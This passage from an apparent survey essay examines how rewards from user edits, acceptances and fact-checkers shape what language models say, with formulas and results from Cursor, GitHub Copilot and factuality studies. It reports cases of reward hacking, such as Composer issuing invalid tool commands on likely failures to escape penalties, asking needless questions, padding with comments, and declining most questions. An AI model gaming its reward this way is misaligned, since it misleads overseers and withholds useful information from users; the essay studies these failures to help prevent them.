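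Many follow-up messages aren't feedback. *WildReward* (2026) classified 10,000 of them from WildChat and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. Self-distillation handles these reasonably well because the scores are usually close to zero when the user changes the subject. But the scores are sometimes slightly positive, especially for words the model had been unsure about. If Chloe asked about something else without checking the date, training could make the model a little more confident in 1987.

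*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to read each follow-up message and score the previous reply as good, bad or neutral. If the message also shows what the assistant should have done, the second model writes a short hint, and the assistant learns from how the hint changes its word probabilities. For example, "That's wrong" would produce only a bad score, while "It opened in 1989" would also produce a hint. Hints carry more information than scores but are rarer, so the assistant is trained on both. In tests with simulated users, it adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

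A reply that satisfies one person's complaint may be worse for others. Liu and colleagues compared new replies from a model stronger than the original assistant, written with and without access to the user's complaint. A scoring model preferred the reply written with the complaint 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

One way to limit this problem is to have the system write down what it has inferred about the user. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, point out that when a model trains directly on past conversations, it is unclear which preferences it has learned. Their system keeps a list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises them as it gets more evidence. After Ana's complaint about length, for example, it might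 record with low confidence that she likes short paragraphs. A version that also kept summaries of past conversations did better than training on the raw history in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.5 points.

### How well the blame fits the errors

The bridge example assumes the model can tell which word a complaint is about. That is easy when the user mentions the date, but harder when the error is somewhere in a long reply.

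Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on solutions to maths and logic problems in which they had located the errors. They gave the model the correct solution and compared how much its word probabilities changed at the first error with how much they changed in correct passages of the same answer. For Qwen3-1.7B the difference was close to zero, between −0.17 and +0.14 standard deviations. The scores didn't even reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

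The difference rose to between 0.75 and 0.99 standard deviations when GPT-5.2 first wrote a critique that quoted the faulty sentences and explained what was wrong. GPT-5.2 had seen only the same correct solution, so the critique helped by identifying the error. Qwen3-1.7B's critiques of its own answers helped much less, with differences of 0.16 to 0.25.

Long calculations are harder to check than a paragraph about a bridge, but the experiment suggests that training on a complaint like "this has mistakes in it" would assign blame almost at random, while a complaint that quotes the sentence containing the mistake could be very useful. An edit helps here because it shows where the user made a change.

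Self-distillation can also make a model sound too sure of itself. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait" in a model's solutions to maths problems. The average solution contained 182.5 such words when the model worked alone and 8.8 when it could see the correct solution. A model trained on the confident solutions then wrote confidently about problems it could not solve. Its accuracy on a competition test fell from 54.8% to 20.2%, even though every solution it had trained on was correct. Training on the hesitant solutions instead left accuracy at 51.0%.

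The same thing could happen with facts. If a user writes "It opened in 1989", the better-informed copy of the model can state the year without hesitation. Training the model to match that copy may teach it the right date for this bridge, but may also teach it to sound confident about bridges whose dates it doesn't know. The effect may well be weaker in ordinary conversation, because most follow-up messages reveal far less than a full solution, and because the words Kim and colleagues counted appeared mainly in the model's working rather than as hedges in finished replies.

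*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes an early attempt at a remedy, a method that also shows the model the answer without the question. Whatever the model can predict from the answer alone is a shortcut, which the method removes before training. After training, the model still expresses uncertainty roughly as often as before.

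## When saying less earns a higher reward

A developer who uses reinforcement learning has to decide how many points a claim earns when a user keeps it and how many it loses when a user deletes it. These numbers determine how likely the user must be to keep a claim for the model to score better by stating it than by leaving it out.

### The break-even point

Let a claim earn *a* points if the user keeps it and cost *b* points if the user deletes it. A claim that the model leaves out scores 0. If users keep the claim with probability *s*, stating it earns on average

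*as* − *b*(1 − *s*)

This is above zero only when *s* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). For example, if a kept claim earns 1 point and a deleted claim loses 3, the threshold is 3/4. A model that maximises this reward will state claims with more than a 75% chance of being kept and leave out the rest.

If a kept claim adds no reward, *a* is 0 and the threshold rises to 1. Leaving a claim out is then better whenever users might delete it. This happens when a developer uses edit cost as a penalty, as in Misra and colleagues' cost-based method. An unedited reply gets the best possible score, 0, so adding a claim that users might delete can only lower the score. The method's penalty for departing from the original model slows the loss of claims but doesn't reward any of them.

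Most tests of language models have the opposite problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a typical test awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the formula, *b* is then 0 and the threshold is 0, so guessing always pays. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* with each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, which leads to the same break-even rule. A threshold of 75% needs a deduction of 3 points. (Their paper prints 2, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

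Their rule depends on whether an answer is right, while a reward from edits depends on whether the user keeps the claim. In an earlier example, users deleted half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones. If a kept claim earns 3 points and a deleted one loses 1, the threshold is a 25% chance of being kept, so even a claim that is certainly false earns 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5, or 1 point on average. A true claim that 80% of users cut for length loses 0.2 points on average. Raising *a* to encourage the model to state more can therefore also encourage false claims that users tend to miss.

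The derivation assumes that the model knows the odds and acts on them exactly, but real models do so only roughly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told Gemma 27B, an open Google model, how confident it had to be before answering. It followed the instruction only in part, since an extra percentage point of confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. That experiment set the threshold in the prompt, and training on a reward might make a model follow the threshold more or less closely.

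### When users fill the gap

Leaving a claim out has a cost if users notice and add it themselves. Let *r* be the probability that a user adds the missing claim, and *c* the cost to the model when that happens. An omission then earns −*rc* instead of 0, and the threshold for stating the claim falls to

(*b* − *rc*)/(*a* + *b*)

Now the model can have a reason to state a claim even when *a* is 0. If the reward drops as much when users add a sentence as when they delete it, the model should include the sentence whenever users are more likely to add it when it is missing than to delete it when it is there.

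In the bridge example, five users in 100 deleted the opening date. If ten in 100 would have added the date themselves had it been missing, the model earns a higher reward by including it. If only two would have, the model earns a higher reward by leaving it out, even though 95% of users were content to have it.

People do sometimes supply missing content. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), participants answered emails on a phone using AI suggestions. When they edited the messages, the researchers counted 25 edits that removed text on the first screen, 11 that added information and 8 that changed details. These people were writing replies they were responsible for, and they could usually add a missing detail from the email or from what they knew. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar bridge often can't fill in what the reply leaves out. The incentive to omit facts is therefore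 strongest when users couldn't have supplied them, and those may be the facts they needed the assistant for.

How directly the user asked also matters. A user who asks when the bridge opened will notice if the reply gives no date and will probably ask again, and a developer can count the second request against the reply. But if the user only asked for a short paragraph about the bridge, they may never notice that the date is missing.

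### Twelve words for a sentence, one for a date

Counting words distorts these penalties further. "The bridge opened in 1987 and carries two lanes of traffic today" has 12 words, so the penalty is 12 for deleting the sentence but 1 for correcting its date.

The expected penalty is 0.12 if one user in 100 deletes the sentence as unnecessary, but only 0.10 if ten in 100 correct the date. A true sentence that few users delete can therefore lower the reward more than an error that many users correct.

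Dividing the number of changed words by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues did in their tests, creates a different problem, because padding can improve the score without improving the reply. Deleting 12 words from a 100-word reply gives a score of 0.12. If the model adds 20 words that the user leaves unchanged, the score improves to 0.10. Counting changed claims instead of words would avoid both distortions, but the developer would need software that reliably identifies claims.

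*RLDE* (2026) gives some idea of how much a model may cut when its reward gives no credit for keeping content. It describes training a model to edit documents, with a penalty for losing meaning. With the penalty, the edited texts were on average 97% as long as the originals and kept 93% of their meaning, by an automatic measure. Without it, they were 55% as long and kept 62% of the meaning. The shorter texts also gained more in readability (14.2 points compared with 10.1), so a developer who looked only at readability would have preferred the model that removed nearly half of the text. The reward in this experiment came from automatic measures, not users' edits.

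### Why vague claims survive

Hedging can also raise the reward. Suppose a model makes 100 exact claims and 100 vague ones, and 20 of each are false. Users catch and delete 80% of the false exact claims but only 10% of the false vague ones, and they keep all the true claims.

| Invented example | 100 exact claims | 100 vague claims |
|---|---|---|
| False | 20 | 20 |
| False and deleted | 16 | 2 |
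| False and kept | 4 | 18 |
| Average reward, with 1 point for keeping and −1 for deleting | 0.68 | 0.96 |

Users delete 16% of exact claims and 2% of vague ones, so vague claims earn a higher reward. A developer who tracked only deletions would see a large improvement, but users who received the vague claims ended up with 18 false claims in their documents instead of 4.

In practice, vague claims are usually false less often than exact ones, which can be a good reason to prefer them. The example keeps the error rates equal to show that the reward favours vagueness even when it makes the model no more accurate. For exact claims to earn as much as vague ones, the developer would have to award about 1.33 points for each exact claim that users keep. Some factuality training includes rewards for detail based on the same idea.

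Readers seem to tolerate vagueness. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed AI-written biographies to 148 employees of their company, IBM. Human annotators had earlier found that 43% of the biographies' claims were false. One group read the original text. Another read it with "[..]" in place of the false claims. A third read vaguer versions, in which a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move "to another country in the 1950s". Two more groups read the original with highlighting.

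On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.22 for the original and 3.87 for both the shortened and the vague versions. Ratings of correctness rose from 3.15 to 3.77 and 3.78. Completeness was 3.45 for the original, 3.43 for the vague version and 3.07 for the shortened one, but these differences weren't statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate fall in completeness. Removing or blurring these claims was an improvement because they were false. The study didn't test whether readers would be equally content with vague versions of true claims, but readers generally couldn't tell true claims from false ones without checking.

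Some users prefer hedges. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, clinicians made drafts less certain more often than more certain. If users are more likely to edit unhedged statements, a model can reduce edits to its replies by hedging in advance.

AI graders may reward hedging too, which matters if a developer uses a model to score replies that no user has edited. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked several models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns. Two other models then reviewed the results on a ten-point scale. When the researchers removed only the added qualifications that the original paragraph didn't support, the average overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. Part of the fall may reflect lost content, because scores fell more when the researchers removed more words.

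Two PhD students checked 60 of these qualifications against the full papers and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. Four other students rated one model's defensive revisions 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for its simple polishing of the same paragraphs. But that model's outright retractions were mostly justified, because they corrected overstated claims. Liao and colleagues could not determine what in the models' training had caused the behaviour.

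### Code editors that suggest less

Coding assistants provide the clearest evidence from deployed products, much of it from the companies' own blog posts. Cursor, a code editor, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by continuing to type. In 2025, the company behind Cursor trained Tab's model on these choices.

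*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains the method using a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. By the formula above, the threshold is 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25), so the model should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes the size of the suggestion into account.

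The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes over the same amount of coding, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mainly stopped making suggestions that programmers would have rejected. That looks like an improvement, although the figures don't show whether the accepted suggestions became shorter or simpler.

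Where the threshold should be depends on the user's time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive it for GitHub Copilot from four quantities:

(time to check the suggestion + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit the code after accepting it)

If checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 40 and editing takes 15, the threshold is 5/(40 − 15), or 20%. This is the earlier formula with *a* as the 20 seconds saved by a good suggestion and *b* as the 5 seconds wasted on a bad one. Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well, so they predicted only how likely a programmer was to accept a suggestion.

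Their data came from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Programmers had rejected about 95% of the quarter of suggestions that looked least promising, so hiding those would lose little. Hiding 52.9% was riskier, because programmers had accepted 8.7% of those. By these figures, the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to about 38%, but about a fifth of accepted suggestions would disappear. (The paper gives the new rate as 45.6%, because its formula subtracts too few of the lost suggestions.) So the acceptance rate can rise a lot even when users lose a considerable amount of useful content.

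### Short suggestions and retained characters

Acceptance rates also favour short suggestions. If each line of code has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a seven-line suggestion has only a 48% chance of being entirely right.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 164 small programming problems. They trained a model on past choices to predict how likely programmers were to accept a suggestion, then used it to score the correct solution to each problem, cut off at every possible point. When the solution's first line or lines were already in place, the suggestion with the highest predicted acceptance rate ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. Every candidate was correct as far as it went, so choosing the highest-scoring one would mean leaving out good code. Short suggestions had no such advantage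 when none of the solution was in place. The researchers note that Copilot may have shown programmers mostly short suggestions, which would have biased the data.

GitHub Copilot had the same problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company then added other targets, including the number of characters that programmers accept and keep in their code. With its new model, accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

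Rewarding length can also go wrong. An early version of GitHub's completion model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced longer completions by adding too many comments, which are notes that don't affect how the program runs. GitHub calls this reward hacking, meaning the model raised its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, and responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

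Copilot's "next edit suggestions" propose changes elsewhere in the file. The table compares each 2025 release of the feature with the previous version, based on tests that randomly assigned users to one or the other. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
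| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In May, as with Cursor, the model showed fewer suggestions and programmers accepted about as much. In November, they seem to have accepted slightly less in total. Fewer interruptions may make up for that, or each accepted suggestion may have been more useful. GitHub reports that some programmers found that the feature made suggestions too often, while others asked for more.

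GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to shared code. The model too often suggested nothing and did worse than an ordinary language model without this training. Pull requests contain the code before and after the change but omit the steps in between. An edit triple also omits these steps, so it doesn't show what the user tried and abandoned before reaching the final version.

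### Questions instead of edits

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out larger tasks and can also reply in words. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how in 2026 Cursor trained it on users' reactions and released an updated version as often as every five hours.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often sensible when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made an additional question worse than an edit, so the share of replies with edits kept falling. The company noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate.

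In another case, Cursor discarded any training example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

Both cases follow from the formula. If the model can end a task with a score of 0, it will do so whenever the expected score for trying is negative. A developer can prevent this by penalizing the model for ending the task without trying, just as omissions lower the expected score when users can add text.

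Cursor also published results from a randomised comparison for Composer 1.5. The model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. A model could improve the first figure by attempting fewer difficult edits, so it was important that the company also tracked the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking less likely to succeed, because they are trying to get something done. This is persuasive for Composer, whose users could see that they had received a question instead of code, but less so for a paragraph about a bridge, where the reader can't see which facts the model left out.

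### When leaving something out is right

A model should leave out a claim when its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. If a true claim is worth *v* to the reader and a false one does harm *h*, the model should include the claim only if its probability of being true is above *h*/(*v* + *h*). With *v* at 1, a minor slip in a casual paragraph might have an *h* of 1 and a threshold of 50%, while a wrong drug dose might have an *h* of 99 and a threshold of 99%. The break-even rule has the same form, but uses the chance of surviving instead of the chance of being true. A reward from edits therefore produces the right omissions only if users notice errors reliably and rarely delete useful true claims.

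Sometimes the model lacks the information it needs. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out that even a perfect model for Tab can't always know what a programmer intends to do next. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a system that drafts answers to business forms. Wherever a person had to decide on a price, the system inserted a placeholder instead of inventing a number. The people who completed the form replaced every placeholder, so these answers had a retention rate of 0%. A reward for retained text would have scored them as complete failures, even though leaving the price open was the right choice.

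What a reply should include can also depend on where the text will go. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), security analysts used an AI system to draft reports for closing 108 tickets. They reused most drafts nearly whole. When they used only part of a draft, they most often kept the analysis and removed the recommended action. A closed ticket may not need a recommendation, but a model that learned to always omit recommendations would be less useful to an analyst who still had to decide what to do.

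### From code to factual prose

The evidence from coding assistants only partly applies to factual prose. A programmer who gets no suggestion writes the code anyway, usually losing a little time, and the code editor can record what they typed. If a paragraph omits an opening date, the reader may never learn it, and the developer has no record of the omission. Testing also exposes some errors in code suggestions that programmers have already accepted, whereas a false date can stay in a document indefinitely.

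Tab can show nothing, but a chat assistant normally has to reply. Pressure to avoid deletions would therefore tend to make its replies contain fewer or vaguer claims, which is closer to Composer asking questions than to Tab showing nothing. The incentive to omit facts that users can't supply themselves is probably stronger in prose than in code, but the evidence doesn't show how strongly a chat model would respond to it.

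Some companies already train models on edits to their prose. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that drafts notes during customer conversations and lets support staff correct errors or add missing details. A language model and human reviewers compare the two versions of each edited note, and the developers train only on edits that clearly improved it. This should exclude many deletions that reflect one person's taste. However, the support staff are better placed than most users of a chat assistant to recognise a missing detail, because they have just taken part in the conversation.

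No one has published a test of deletion training on a chat assistant, so the closest evidence from real chat replies comes from an experiment that used heart reactions instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models for Meta's chatbot to attract these reactions, which users had attached to about 0.1% of its messages. They first trained a scoring model to predict whether a message would receive a heart, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

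In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts to a model trained with a small weight on this score and 28% more to one trained with a larger weight. The replies became noticeably more cheerful, but the models' scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model added repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The scoring model also sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely send a heart to an assistant that declines to help.

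This reward encourages the model to add things people like, whereas edit cost encourages it to remove things they might change. A popular reply earns points, and a false claim lowers the reward only if it makes the user withhold a heart. Han and colleagues did not count hedges or checkable claims, so their experiment can't show whether the more popular replies were also less informative.

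## What happens to claims when models are trained for accuracy

Researchers who train models for factual accuracy count the claims in a reply. Most of the rewards they use come from software that checks each claim and penalises those it can't confirm, much as a careful user would delete false statements. Unlike a user, the software checks every claim and never penalises a true one for taking up space. These experiments therefore show roughly what a model would learn from deletions if people deleted only for accuracy.

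### Counting supported claims

The software splits a reply into short statements that make one claim each. It then compares each claim with evidence, usually web search results or Wikipedia, and labels it as supported or unsupported. If a reply makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its factual precision is

*P* = *S*/*T*

*S* on its own is the reply's detail level. A reply with a single correct claim has perfect precision, so some researchers also choose a number *K* of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and calculate recall at *K*:

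*R* = min(1, *S*/*K*)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (*P*) and recall (*R*), 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. With *K* at 20, a reply with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.80. A reply with five supported claims out of five has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.40. The longer reply therefore has a higher F1 despite its lower precision.

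The F1 score depends heavily on *K*, which researchers often set to the median number of claims in the replies they are comparing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored the same biographies with different values of *K*, and the F1 fell from 0.44 at *K* = 5 to 0.33 at *K* = 29.

None of these measures detects vagueness. "It opened in the late 1980s" and "It opened in 1987" each count as one supported claim. A model could raise its precision and keep its detail level just by making its claims vaguer.

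### Rewarding precision alone

A reward for precision should make replies shorter. Suppose nine of a reply's ten claims are supported, and the model could add another that has an 80% chance of being true. Adding it would lower the expected precision from 0.90 to 9.8/11, or 0.89. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the reply.

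Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, note that many earlier studies found shorter, less detailed replies, but their own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B had a different result. They first had the model write ten replies to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned it on the most precise reply to each. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per reply fell by about a quarter, from 23.5 to 17.5. This stage resembles training a model to imitate carefully trimmed drafts.

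They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that had up to three parts:

*S*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

The first part is almost the same as precision, and the second rewards detail. *J* is 1 if a language model rates the reply above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights λ and μ. The table shows averages over six sets of questions, and GPT-4o judged the final comparisons.

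| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
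| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, and the replies also became more detailed. The extra 1 in the reward's denominator may partly explain the added detail, because it slightly favours longer replies. A reply with five claims, all supported, scores 5/6, or 0.83, while one with 20 claims, all supported, scores 20/21, or 0.95.

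Yet GPT-4o preferred these replies to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Some of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the reward for detail encouraged more of these irrelevant facts, and the win rate fell to 36.9% even though both precision and detail improved.

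The relevance reward fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by 1.6 points. With all three parts, the weight on detail determined how much the model wrote. With the larger weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the less relevant material also came back.

Chen and colleagues also tried DPO. More accurate replies tend to be shorter, so to keep the model from just learning to write less, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. Precision reached 67.8% with an average of 25.7 supported claims, but the win rate was only 37.8%. A developer using edit triples can't easily take the same precaution, since a user's deletion always makes the final version shorter.

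### When models turn brief

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave long answers a reward of 1 if every claim was supported and 0 if any was not, and deducted up to 0.2 each for formatting errors and for a lack of detail. Replies became shorter, as one would expect.

This strongly favours short replies, for the same reason that acceptance rates favour short code suggestions. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, a reply with five claims is fully supported 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. Even if the short reply loses the full 0.2 for lack of detail and the long one loses nothing, the short reply scores higher on average (0.57 compared with 0.36).

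The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The last column multiplies the number of claims by their accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy of claims | Claims per reply | Implied true claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact (detailed questions on many subjects) | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

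The training was worthwhile on biographies, where the original model was wrong most of the time. The trained model made half as many claims but a larger number of true ones, even though it declined to answer about 30% of the questions. On LongFact, where the original model was already about 90% accurate, the training removed six true claims from each reply and only about two false ones. The same training can therefore remove mostly correct information on easy questions, even if it removes mostly errors on hard ones.

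Wang and colleagues describe brief, uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking in their experiments. They tried two other ways to prevent it. One gave the model a point whenever a language model judged its reply more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter replies because the original model's long ones contained so many errors.

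The other remedy rewarded the model according to how many claims it made compared with the original model. Replies became longer, but this version was the least accurate on all three tests. Its reward counted false claims as well as true ones, whereas Chen and colleagues' reward for detail counted only supported claims. That may be why their reward added so much detail with little loss of precision, though the two teams used different models and questions.

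Their training on short trivia questions suggests that models learn caution more easily than facts. A right answer scored 1 point, "I don't know" 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. In the first 40 steps of training, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers fell sharply while its accuracy hardly rose. Accuracy began to climb steadily only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. If training on deletions works similarly, a developer who stops early might get a model that withholds more claims but hasn't learned more facts.

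### Rewards that penalise omissions

A reward can discourage omissions if the developer has a list of facts the reply should include. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, built such lists from the model's own answers. They had the original model answer each question eight times, checked its claims against Wikipedia, and kept the most important supported ones. During training, the model lost reward if it left these facts out or contradicted them. The list contained only facts the model had already stated correctly, so it gave the model no reason to guess at things it didn't know.

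A separate reward measured truthfulness, using a small model trained to recognise the original model's false claims. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, with precision and recall on questions about Wikipedia topics (*K* = 32) and win rate on LongFact.

| Reward for factual accuracy | Precision | Recall | Comparisons won against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
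| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| List of known facts only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Equal weight on each | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, recall fell by almost half, but on LongFact it rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633. With both rewards, the model became more precise on the Wikipedia questions without losing recall. A developer who trains on deletions could use a similar list to penalise omissions that users don't notice.

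Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a reward for covering a list of points that a good answer should include. The model's replies became long and less accurate, and won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model. When the reward also measured the share of sentences that were both correct and needed to cover the list, the replies covered about as many of the points at well under half the length, and won 68.0% of comparisons.

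### Five methods on the same test

These results are hard to compare because each team used different questions, models and measures. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods, including Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each one and tested all five versions on the same questions. No method clearly beat the original model overall. The table shows the results for biographies.

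| Method | Claims per reply | Supported claims | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

FAITH has the highest precision in the table because its replies averaged just three words, compared with 274 for the original model. The method begins by fine-tuning on short answers from quiz-style datasets, and the model then answered requests for a biography in the same style. On another set of open-ended requests, its precision was 0.10 when the researchers scored replies without claims as zero and 0.78 when they excluded those replies.

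A model's accuracy score can rise because it declines more questions, as happened with KnowRL. KnowRL reported that its trained model's accuracy had more than doubled on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Amatya and colleagues found a similar improvement in the released model, from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only among the questions it tried to answer. The share it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine in 500 to two. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds.

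FactGRPO's reward gave credit for true but irrelevant claims. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, a version trained without the relevance reward said it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The reply scored 0.93 out of 1 for factual accuracy. Supported but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, but the share was between 36% and 46% for every method that wrote long replies. Although FactGRPO's reward favours such padding, the comparison doesn't show that training with it produced more padding than the other methods did.

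The poor overall results are only weak evidence against the methods. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. One released model, FactAlign's, did improve. It made about as many claims as the model it started from (45 per reply compared with 46), but made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones.

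The checking software also makes mistakes. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the software's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The software can label a claim unsupported only because its search didn't find the right page, much as a user might delete a correct date after failing to confirm it. Training on such labels may therefore teach a model to avoid true facts that are hard to look up.

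### Removing claims to meet an error target

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and deletes its doubtful claims afterwards. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from past examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a set of test questions. Software splits the replies into claims and gives each claim a score for how certain the model is.
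2. For each reply, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim.
3. The developer sorts these cutoffs and picks one that would have been high enough for the desired share of replies. With 99 test questions and a target error rate of 10%, this is the 90th cutoff from the bottom.
4. When the model answers a new question, the software deletes every claim that scores below the cutoff.

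At least 90% of new replies will then contain no false claims, as long as the new questions are of the same kind as the test questions. That figure is an average, so the share may be lower for some subjects. With GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

A reply with nothing left in it counts as fully correct, which can make the method look much better than it is. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports a test with GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on questions people typed into Google. Before filtering, 65% of its answers were fully supported. With a target of 95%, 89% of the remaining answers were fully supported, but only 17% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 100 questions, the number of fully supported answers fell from 65 to about 15, and the number of unsupported answers fell from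 35 to about two.

That might be a good trade for questions about drug doses, but hardly for an everyday assistant. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recommends reporting how many claims survive and how many replies are left empty, alongside accuracy. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) adds that the filters work less reliably when the questions change or the model is given irrelevant documents. It also proposes measuring whether a filtered reply still contains enough to answer the question.

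### Making doubtful claims vaguer

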